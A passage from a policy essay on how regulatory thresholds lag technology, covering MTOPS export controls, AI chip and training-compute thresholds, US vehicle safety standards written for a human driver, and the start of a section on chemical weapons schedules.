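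The profile keeps the advantage of a bundle but covers only one kind of product, so experts can rewrite it without reopening the general method. ND iTC (2025), the technical community for network devices, issued version 4.0 of its profile's supporting document on 25 November 2025. Profile writers must also state what they assume about a product's surroundings. The network device profile has assumed, for example, that nobody uses the device as a general-purpose computer. The Orange Book left most such assumptions unwritten. When an assumption is written down, a buyer can check whether it still holds once the product starts to be used in a new way.

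The Orange Book remained in use for some years after it was replaced. The US evaluation programme's *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)*, from about 1999, ruled out new evaluations under it, though some were still running. The Department of Defense's *Information Assurance (IA)* (2002) cancelled the standard on 24 October 2002. The Orange Book's foreword had promised regular reviews, but the department issued no new edition after 1985 and relied on interpretations instead.

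The Common Criteria did much less for products that keep changing. Under the Common Criteria (2004) rules, a product counts as changed if it receives a bug fix or if the same software runs on different hardware. The certificate covers the new version only after a maintenance process, so a customer who promptly installs a security fix may be running an uncertified product. When someone on a Linux mailing list asked for the equivalent of the old ratings-maintenance programme, Schaufler (2006), in *LSPP requirements*, replied drily that a new evaluation was supposedly "no big deal" because the changes would be small.

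Lipner writes that early evaluations still required extensive design documents and frequent rulings on interpretation. Starting in the late 1990s, vulnerability researchers showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. The member countries eventually decided that the detailed examinations had no benefit and switched to profiles that specify a narrow set of features and the tests for each.

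This makes evaluation more predictable, but someone must first write the profile. The US scheme accepts only products that fit a profile it has approved, so a new kind of product has to wait until a committee agrees on one. That is slow, but a missing profile is easier to notice than a C2 rating's failure to cover the network. Nobody has yet found an affordable way to judge a whole operating system, even with the new structure. In early 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the task for which the Defense Department had created the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

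## Computing power as a legal threshold, from 1990s export controls to AI models

Orange Book evaluators examined each product in detail, which could take more than a year. Officials who controlled computer exports in the same period used a much faster method. They rated each machine's theoretical speed with one number and required a licence for any machine above a set level. Governments have since used the same method for AI chips and AI models. The number stands in for a danger that officials can't easily measure, such as a computer's usefulness for designing weapons, so the method works only while a higher number still indicates more danger.

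### MTOPS

From the early 1990s, the US Commerce Department rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated the rating from a machine's specifications, without running a program on it. In 1992, exporting any computer rated above 195 MTOPS required a licence (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). Only a few fast computers existed at the time, and nearly all were single machines.

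In January 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy any computer without a licence, while Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, faced a near-embargo. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The limits in the table from 1996 onwards are those for Tier 3 buyers.

| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
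| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers; 6,500 for military buyers from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

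The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. These were parameter changes, which officials could make by editing a number. But the number gradually lost its connection with danger. The White House, in *Export Controls on Computers* (1999), reported that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between levels of computing power that were militarily useful and levels that were not. Officials instead based the limit on what manufacturers were about to sell in large quantities. In August 2000 they expected 26,000-MTOPS machines to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000.

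GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an investigation by Congress's audit office, criticised this reasoning. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report justifying the new limit covered only 22 of them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made similar criticisms of the 2002 increase, as did its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) of the 2006 limit.

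### A desktop computer crosses the line

Congress made the threshold harder to change. A defence law for fiscal year 1998, enacted in November 1997, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but the new level took effect only 180 days after he justified it to Congress.

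President Clinton sent Congress such a justification on 26 July 1999, for a level of 6,500 MTOPS. The new level would therefore take effect on 23 January 2000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). On 31 August Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer. TechJunkie rates the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS. Apple made an advertisement about the restriction, with the theme from *The Great Escape* and a narrator announcing that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon (Tom's Hardware, *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*). Speaking for the computer industry, Dan Hoydysh told a Senate committee that Apple had been unable to sell the G4 in more than 50 countries until January (*Statement of Dan Hoydysh*, 2000). IBM had the same problem with its Aptiva home computer.

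The industry's account was somewhat exaggerated. The G4 was far below the civilian licence limit, which the Bureau had already raised to 12,300 MTOPS. Apart from sales to military buyers, the obstacle was the notification level that Congress had set. A firm that sells a few supercomputers a year can file a notice and wait ten days for each one, but a firm that sells desktops through shops cannot do that for every sale. The drafters had assumed that fast computers would be rare and expensive.

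Congress responded in October 2000 by cutting the wait to 60 days, a change the House had backed by 415 votes to 8. *High Performance Computer Export* records that the level of 85,000 MTOPS took effect on 20 March 2001, two months after the President's report.

### Why clusters broke the metric

A faster procedure could not solve the problem of clusters, which are ordinary computers linked by a network and software to work on one task. GAO reported that by 2000 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The licence limit for a Tier 3 buyer was 28,000 MTOPS.

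Officials rated each computer separately as it left the country, so a limit on single machines could not control what a buyer assembled from many. An institute needed a licence to order one 70,000-MTOPS computer. Without a licence, it could order about twenty computers with the fastest mass-market chips of August 2000, rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS each, and join them together after delivery. If the government raised the limit to 70,000, the institute could buy more machines. If it lowered the limit far enough to stop the institute, it would have to license ordinary office computers.

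MTOPS also depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast the processor fetched data from memory or exchanged data with other processors, which matter most in a cluster. Two clusters with the same total could therefore perform very differently. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, so a controlled supercomputer still had advantages over a cluster of PCs.

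The Commerce Department's technical advisers considered three replacements, none of which would have dealt with clusters. The first was to count processors, but experts disagreed about what counted as one. The second was to measure power consumption, but two equally capable machines could use different amounts. The third was a standard benchmark program, which some industry representatives opposed because designers could build machines to get around it.

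A 1995 Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments judged MTOPS a poor basis for export control. By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies had all called for abandoning it. President Clinton supported ending the controls but kept them because the 1997 law required it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law's provisions. Defenders of MTOPS argued that an imperfect common measure was better than none.

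The government could also block the sale of any computer, however slow, to a buyer connected with weapons programmes, and it published a list of such buyers. Clustering did not affect this power, but it was hard to enforce. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre, and report a backlog of about 700 inspections in 2002.

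### The 2006 replacement

In December 2005, the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed on a new formula for computer performance, called Adjusted Peak Performance. The US adopted it on 24 April 2006 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula counts only the high-precision (64-bit) additions and multiplications that scientific programs use, and multiplies the result by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, or 0.3 for other processors. A vector machine therefore reached the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillion operations a second) at a raw speed of about 0.83 teraflops, while a machine built from ordinary chips reached it at 2.5 teraflops.

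The Bureau did not try to control clusters of ordinary computers, acknowledging that China had already built some that ranked among the 500 fastest computers in the world. The new rule was narrower than the old one but more likely to work, because it covered only specialised machines that a foreign buyer could not easily imitate.

According to the same document, one section on licence processing times still contained a level of 500 MTOPS because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it when they raised the others. Drafters who repeat a threshold in several places have to update each one. The reporting duty in the 1997 law also outlasted the metric. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, the President had to justify another increase to Congress in June 2016.

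### AI chips designed to fit the rules

In October 2022 the Bureau restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was the number of operations the chip performed per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 (624 trillion 8-bit operations a second) and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

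Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with a transfer rate of 400. The more powerful H800 followed in 2023, with the same reduction. Unlike MTOPS, this rule included a condition on the links between processors, but it applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that failed one of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

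In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the transfer rate from the metric, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to trigger the controls. It also added "performance density", the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without a density limit, customers could have bought many small chips, each below the score threshold, and combined them, much as cluster builders had done in the 1990s.

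Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. A chip below 2,400 needed no licence if its density was also below 3.2, and the H20's was about 2.9. The H20 was much slower than Nvidia's best chips at training models, but its memory was faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. Memory speed matters greatly when a finished model generates answers. The 2023 metric measured a chip's usefulness for training models much better than its usefulness for running them, which was a growing use. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and transfer speeds, but reversed its position that summer. In January 2026 the Bureau eased sales of some stronger chips to China, and this time its criteria included memory speed.

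Officials needed a year to change the chip rule's metric and more than a decade to replace MTOPS. The Bureau could rewrite the chip rule itself, and it could see from Nvidia's product list how firms were getting around it. Still, manufacturers can work out from a published number exactly what to build. Nvidia designed its chips to stay under the chip rule's threshold, whereas the G4 had crossed the MTOPS threshold through ordinary progress.

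### Counting the operations that train a model

Governments then began to apply thresholds to AI models themselves. The measure is the number of operations, mostly additions and multiplications, used to train the model. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about twelve days to perform 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the US, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier AI, uses the same threshold. Developers of models above it must publish a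 report when they release a new model. The strictest duties apply to developers whose group revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review.

Compute was a reasonable stand-in for ability because models improved predictably as developers used more of it in training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds the practical reasons that outsiders can measure and detect large amounts of compute and that few companies make the necessary chips. The connection was imperfect from the start because better methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute each year.

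Reinforcement learning weakens the connection further. A developer has a trained model attempt tasks and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Both the AI Act and SB 53 count the computing power this uses, but it may add only a little to the total while making the model much better at mathematics or programming. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that reinforcement learning needs less communication between machines, so a developer can spread it over several sites, where it is harder to detect.

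With distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger model's ability, but its own training may use little computing. Under the AI Act's recitals, the computing used to generate such training data counts toward the small model's total, but the computing used to train the larger model does not obviously count. In June 2025 New York's legislature tried to close this gap by passing a bill that also covered distilled models whose training cost more than $5 million in computing.

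Users can also use compute after a model's release by running it, which engineers call inference. A model may write out long chains of reasoning, or try the same problem many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none attaches any duty to inference compute.

### A worked example

*Beyond Training* considers an ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that can make many attempts. Suppose the developer of the second model spends 8 × 10²³ operations on basic training and 2 × 10²³ on reinforcement learning. The total of 10²⁴ is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one.

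Suppose an answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and users let the model try each question a hundred times. Each question takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and a million questions take 2 × 10²², a fiftieth of the operations the developer used for training. The model would have to answer about five billion questions to use up the 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations the developer saved. A criminal group searching a few thousand programs for security flaws would not come close to that. The comparison is most realistic for tasks like finding security flaws, where a computer can check which attempt succeeded. A hundred attempts at an essay help less, because someone has to pick the best.

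The first developer has duties under both laws, and the second may have none, although their models can do the same thing. AI regulators rate a model by the computing power used to train it and miss the power a user adds later, just as export officials rated a computer when it was shipped and missed the power a buyer added by clustering. A lower threshold would cover the second developer, but also many others whose models are harmless.

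The right threshold also depends on what regulators want it to cover. They must raise it as companies spend more on training if they want to cover only the most advanced models, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI and finds prohibitions starting at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. One proposal also sets a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. That limit would cover the second developer in the example.

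### The case for keeping the number

The researcher Sara Hooker has called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Defenders of the thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, but defend its use as a first filter. A developer plans how much computing it will use before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Counting operations adds little work, because the company has to track its computing anyway. Very few developers come near 10²⁶ operations, so a university department or a small firm can usually tell at once that it is exempt.

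California's legislators wrote these advantages into SB 53. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. A count that included inference would do badly on the first point, because nobody knows before training how much customers will use a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* still recommends including it, since users can substitute inference compute for training compute and vice versa.

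The filtering argument fits the AI Act better than SB 53. In the EU, crossing 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can contest it, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold that pose systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act. Under SB 53, a model at or below 10²⁶ operations is outside the definition of a frontier model, whatever it can do. The EU's approach therefore holds up better if compute becomes a worse guide to risk, provided that the Commission finds out about dangerous models below the threshold.

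### Tests of ability and rules for companies

Regulators could instead test what a model can do, such as whether it can find unknown software flaws or help someone make a pathogen. This measures the danger more directly and does not depend on the training method. But the developer learns the result only after paying for the training, and may weaken the model for the test or train it to do well on the questions. The computer industry raised a similar objection to benchmarks in 2000. A test also has to allow for tools and extra attempts that users may add later. Capability tests are therefore more useful for deciding what a covered developer must do than for deciding who is covered.

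In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan also proposed regulating companies instead of models, based on how much a company spends on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have duties for all its riskier work, including models it distils from others or uses only internally. It couldn't avoid these duties by splitting its computing among several models, and regulators would not need a new definition whenever training methods changed. The proposal resembles the old export controls on particular buyers, which computer clusters did not weaken.

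Such a rule depends on its own assumption, that dangerous models come from companies with large budgets. Distillation makes that less certain, since a small firm can start from someone else's model. Spending figures also depend on accounting choices and may include research unrelated to advanced models. SB 53's $500 million revenue test differs from such a rule because it applies in addition to the compute test. A company with billions in revenue has no duties under the law if it trains every model with 10²⁶ operations or fewer. The revenue test spares smaller developers but does not extend the law to powerful models trained with less compute.

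### The position at the end of 2026

Training compute is still the usual trigger for regulation, and other states are copying California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law, SB 53, with those that New York and Illinois have since enacted. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy, and treat which companies to cover as a question California still has to work out.

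The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, could create the first comprehensive national framework for AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The level of any computing threshold is already in dispute. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the figure already used in the EU. Leading models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, and Sacks said the proposed threshold would burden smaller developers and favour the richest laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). A higher threshold would answer that objection but would exempt more models that get their ability from later training or inference.

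Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", taking account of technical developments and international standards. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. Yearly review is frequent for technology law. The department may recommend changing the compute figure or replacing the compute test altogether.

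The department cannot make the change itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with the annual report, according to a California Assembly analysis. Elected members therefore still decide who must obey the law, but a failure the department reports one year could remain the next. Clinton's officials were similarly constrained with MTOPS, because they recognised that the measure had failed but needed Congress to remove it.

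## Vehicle safety standards that assume a human driver

American car safety standards assume that a person sits behind a steering wheel. The drafters never stated this as a condition, and nobody had reason to monitor it the way officials could monitor a computing threshold, which is a single number. The assumption is built into definitions, test procedures and instructions about where to put a warning light, and its full extent became clear only when engineers designed cars without a steering wheel.

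The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Each numbered standard covers one part of a car, such as brakes (135), lamps (108) or rear visibility (111). Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. The agency tests some cars afterwards and investigates doubtful cases.

### The driver in the text

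The regulations define the driver as the occupant who sits "immediately behind the steering control system". For decades this described exactly one person in every moving car, but it describes no one in a software-driven car with no steering wheel or pedals. The clauses that mention the driver then no longer refer to anyone.

| Standard | Wording | In a car without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
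| 135, brakes | Brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control" | There is no pedal, and the software has no foot |
| 108, lamps | Headlamp beams change by "a simple movement of the driver's hand or foot" | The software changes them electronically |
| 126, stability control | Testers measure "steering wheel angle" | There is no wheel to measure |
| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors must show the road from 10.7 metres behind "the driver's eyes" | The cameras may be on the bumper |
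| 101, controls and displays | Warning lights must be "visible to a [belted] driver" | The software receives the warning as data |
| 207, seats | Each car needs "an occupant seat for the driver" | The software needs no seat |
| 110, tyres | A label goes on the "driver's side B-pillar" | The car still has a left side |

The word "driver" serves several purposes in these standards. On the tyre label it only marks a location, so "left" would work as well. The brake standard mentions the foot to describe how the brakes are applied. The warning light exists so that somebody can act on it, and passengers may still want to know that the brakes are failing. Deleting every mention of the driver would remove some protection. Standard 208, for example, requires a seat-belt warning only at the driver's seat, but an unbelted passenger in a robotaxi could be in any seat.

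Researchers at the Volpe Center, the Transportation Department's research centre, reviewed the standards in 2016. They first looked for explicit or implicit references to a human driver and found them in many standards. They then imagined 13 kinds of automated vehicle, from ordinary cars with some automation to driverless vehicles with unusual cabins, and asked which standards each would have trouble meeting. Automated cars of conventional design had potential problems with only two standards, one on brakes and one on theft and rollaway prevention. Designs without driver controls or with rearranged seats had potential problems with many more.

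Automation alone therefore caused few conflicts with the standards. Waymo, which runs the leading American robotaxi service, has not needed an exemption from these clauses because its cars still have a steering wheel and pedals.

### The software as driver

Google wrote to NHTSA on 12 November 2015 about a planned car without a steering wheel or pedals. The company argued that such controls could make the car more dangerous, because passengers might override the software. It offered three ways to read "driver". The word could be meaningless in such a car, so that clauses mentioning a driver did not apply, or it could mean the software, or whoever sat in the left front seat.

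NHTSA (2016) replied on 4 February that it would treat the software as the driver. The agency reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" does the driving. It also agreed that no standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

This helped Google less than it might seem. The company had asked about some 50 passages in 17 standards. Ten of them mentioned the driver only to specify a location, and NHTSA let Google use the left side or the left front seat instead. A clause on worn brake linings also caused no trouble, because manufacturers could either warn the driver or make the linings visible from outside the car, which works with or without a human driver.

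For most of the other passages, NHTSA accepted the software as the driver but would not agree that the car complied, sometimes because the wording was plain. Google said its software could stop the car in every braking test, and NHTSA answered that the standard still required a foot control. The turn signal was a closer case. Standard 108 requires it to cancel itself when the steering wheel turns back. Google's signal would cancel according to the position of the steering rack, the part that turns the wheels, and NHTSA agreed that this appeared to be what the drafters would have wanted. But the same clause also requires a "manually operated control" for cancelling, and Google's car had none. The agency explained that an interpretation can clarify a rule but cannot contradict its text.

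### Why a new reading was not enough

In other cases the wording allowed Google's reading, but NHTSA had no test for it. The 1966 law behind the standards requires them to be objective. In 1972 a federal appeals court interpreted this to mean that a test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and that whether a car passes must depend on instrument readings rather than opinions. The court sent a crash protection rule back to NHTSA because the rule did not specify the test dummy precisely enough.

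Testers can check whether a human driver would see a warning light by working from a seat and an eye position with fixed measurements. Software receives the warning as an electronic signal, and in 2016 NHTSA had no procedure for confirming that the signal arrived or that the software used it. If Google had certified its car under the new reading, the agency could not have checked the claim, so it concluded that it needed a test before it could accept that such a car complied.

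This reading was stricter than necessary for brakes, since testers can measure a car's stopping distance whether a person or software applies the brake. It was easier to justify for rear visibility, because nobody had worked out what a car's sensors must detect to match what a person sees in good mirrors, and a generous reading would have left manufacturers to decide this themselves.

### Temporary exemptions

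NHTSA suggested that Google ask for exemptions while the agency considered new rules. The law lets the agency exempt vehicles from particular standards for two or three years. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, a manufacturer must meet at least one of four conditions, and the exemption must be consistent with the public interest. Robotaxi companies rely mainly on the condition that the vehicle is, overall, at least as safe as one that complies. Under that condition, a manufacturer can sell or deploy at most 2,500 exempted vehicles a year.

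For a decade, companies rarely used this route. General Motors applied in 2018 and again in 2022, and Ford in 2021, but they withdrew their petitions before NHTSA ruled on them. In February 2020 the agency allowed Nuro, a maker of small delivery vehicles with no room for people, to build up to 5,000 over two years without mirrors or a conventional windshield, but Nuro built far fewer.

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, first tried to do without an exemption. Its robotaxi has two rows of seats facing each other and no manual controls. The company certified that the vehicle met the standards under its own reading of them, and NHTSA opened an audit in 2023. In a letter to the agency, Zoox defended its reading as "reasonable and logical" but acknowledged NHTSA's position that the standards require hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors.

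In August 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides, as Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Driverless Car Gets Clearance From Regulator* (2025) reported. The letter of permission covered only the vehicles it listed and barred Zoox from charging for rides. Zoox applied for a commercial exemption the same month, and in July 2026 it became the first robotaxi company to receive one for a vehicle without a steering wheel. The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

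NHTSA's summary lists parts of eight standards that the Zoox vehicle does not have to meet, including those on wipers, mirrors and brakes. Zoox must also operate under "Operational Authorizations", which NHTSA can keep narrow at first and widen as the driving software matures, without granting a new exemption each time.

### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA began with the standards that protect people in a crash. In March 2022 it issued a final rule, *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*. In an ordinary car, the front passenger's airbag has to be safe for children as well as adults, but the driver's airbag does not, because children do not drive. Without a steering wheel, the left front seat is a passenger seat and a child may sit in it, so the rule extended the passenger requirements to that seat. It also removed crash protection requirements for vehicles that carry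 only goods, since they have no occupants to protect.

The rule introduced the term "manually operated driving controls" and based several requirements on whether a car has them. Earlier drafters had assumed that every car would. The rule made the presence of these controls an explicit condition, which a manufacturer can check before designing the car.

The standards on controls, visibility and braking took much longer. NHTSA (2018) asked the public which rules stood in the way of automated cars and attached the list of standards that Volpe had identified. A research report that NHTSA published in 2020 set out options for rewriting 12 standards and their tests. Proposals for several of the most obvious changes appeared only in 2026:

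- A car without manual controls would no longer need a display showing the driver which gear it is in, under NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*.
- Such cars would be exempt from the standards on windshield defrosting and wiping. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the operative words, "vehicles without manually operated driving controls are excepted from this standard".
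- Manufacturers could put the tyre label on the left side of the car, as the National Law Review explains. NHTSA had accepted the same solution for Google ten years earlier.

The brake proposal of 26 June 2026 needed more care because cars without pedals still have to stop. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that only cars with manual controls would need a brake pedal. In other cars, the "service brake control" would be the part that turns an electronic command into physical force. Testers now measure stopping distance from the moment a foot presses the pedal. In a car without a pedal, they would start measuring when the software sends the braking command. The maximum stopping distances would stay the same for all cars. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, and the braking system could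 not depend solely on commands from outside the vehicle.

The proposal would also drop a current requirement unrelated to automation, that parking brakes work by friction. Earlier drafters included it because they thought parking brakes might have to serve as emergency brakes. The brake would still have to pass the existing test of holding the car for five minutes on a 20 percent slope, and it would need a mechanical hold that does not depend on electric power.

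NHTSA has also announced plans to change the standards on controls, lamps, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels. In September 2026 it said it had eight rulemakings under way and expected to finish them "in the coming months". It warned that the existing standards remained in force until then.

### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla didn't wait for the changes or ask for an exemption. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, after certifying that it met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine how far Tesla had treated some standards as inapplicable to a car of this kind. The agency estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

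If Tesla did so, its argument resembles the first reading Google offered in 2015, under which clauses about the driver have no meaning in a car without one. NHTSA did not adopt that reading for Google, although it said some clauses might be unnecessary. Tesla's reasoning is not public. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company answered the agency's 21 questions, but that the public version of its answers contains no information.

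The outcome will affect manufacturers other than Tesla. Exempted vehicles are subject to a yearly limit and conditions that do not apply to self-certified ones. If a manufacturer can avoid these restrictions by declaring a clause inapplicable, it has little reason to apply for an exemption, and Zoox, which did apply, will be at a disadvantage.

### The Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries but not the United States, explicitly assumes a human driver. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and the convention defines a driver as a person, including someone herding cattle along a road. Article 8 also requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals at all times, much as later rules on AI agents expect a human overseer to be able to step in.

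Countries have amended the treaty twice for automated driving. The first amendment, which took effect in March 2016, accepted systems that influence how a vehicle is driven if they met international vehicle regulations or if the driver could override them or switch them off. The treaty still required a driver.

Article 34 bis, in force since 14 July 2022, removed that obstacle. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on how such vehicles may operate. This applies only within the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so any country can still require a human driver.

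The amendment took effect about 18 months after the United Nations circulated it. Under the convention, a proposed amendment passes unless at least a third of the member countries object or ask for a conference within a year, and it takes effect six months later. NHTSA has needed more than ten years, but its task is much larger. The treaty contained one general duty, which a single article could qualify, and left the technical work to national authorities. Germany, for example, passed a law in 2021 that allows driverless cars in approved areas but requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the system remotely.

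### Exemptions as the interim default

Exemptions have kept much of the standards' protection in place. A vehicle that NHTSA excuses from having a pedal or wipers must still meet the standards outside its exemption, and the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle as a whole is no less safe. The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year limits the harm if the manufacturer is wrong. NHTSA can also order recalls for safety defects in any car, whatever its controls, because that power does not depend on how the standards refer to drivers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, supported Zoox's petition and presents exemptions as a controlled way to gather the safety data that new standards will need (R Street Institute, 2026).

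Exemptions have also been slow to obtain. Zoox waited almost a year for a decision, and NHTSA has acknowledged that the process, designed for conventional vehicles, is too slow for automated ones, according to Baker Donelson. The yearly limit is also too low for a successful product. Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Only Congress can raise the limit. In 2017 the House voted to raise it in steps to 100,000 vehicles per manufacturer, but the bill failed in the Senate.

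Whether exemptions delayed a permanent fix to the standards is less clear. They gave NHTSA a way to postpone it, and the agency did not propose changing the foot-brake clause until ten years after telling Google that a change was needed. But the agency was also under little pressure to finish, because few companies asked for exemptions in those years and some gave up for reasons of their own. Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped developing its robotaxi after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

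NHTSA tried to improve the interim arrangement with a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Companies would have accepted reporting duties and independent assessment in return for a route to exemptions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory because unproven technology would be running on public roads. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, expecting few companies to join.

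Safety groups have a more basic complaint, which neither exemptions nor the 2026 proposals address. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios (*Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, 2026) that there was "no evidence yet" that automated vehicles are safe. Federal standards have traditionally covered the car, while the states tested and licensed the driver. Driving software is part of the car, but no federal standard measures how well it drives. In its Zoox decision, NHTSA acknowledged this gap and said it had no authority to require better driving as a condition of an exemption. A robotaxi with an unused steering wheel may therefore comply with every standard even if its software drives badly.

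The law requires safety tests to be objective, and writing an objective test for driving software is harder than replacing the word "pedal" in an existing standard. A tester can repeat a braking run on a dry track but cannot repeat every situation a car meets in traffic. In July 2026 NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an engineering standards organisation, to gather data for the first driving-software standards.

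## Chemical weapons schedules: an amendable list under a general prohibition

The brake standard required a foot control, so Google could not certify a car without a brake pedal. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this kind of problem because it defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. Its ban therefore covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet. The chemicals that inspectors routinely monitor are listed in an annex, which member countries can change without renegotiating the treaty.

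The convention opened for signature in 1993, took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries it out. Its main bodies are a Conference of all members, a smaller Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat led by a Director-General.

### A ban by purpose and a list for inspectors

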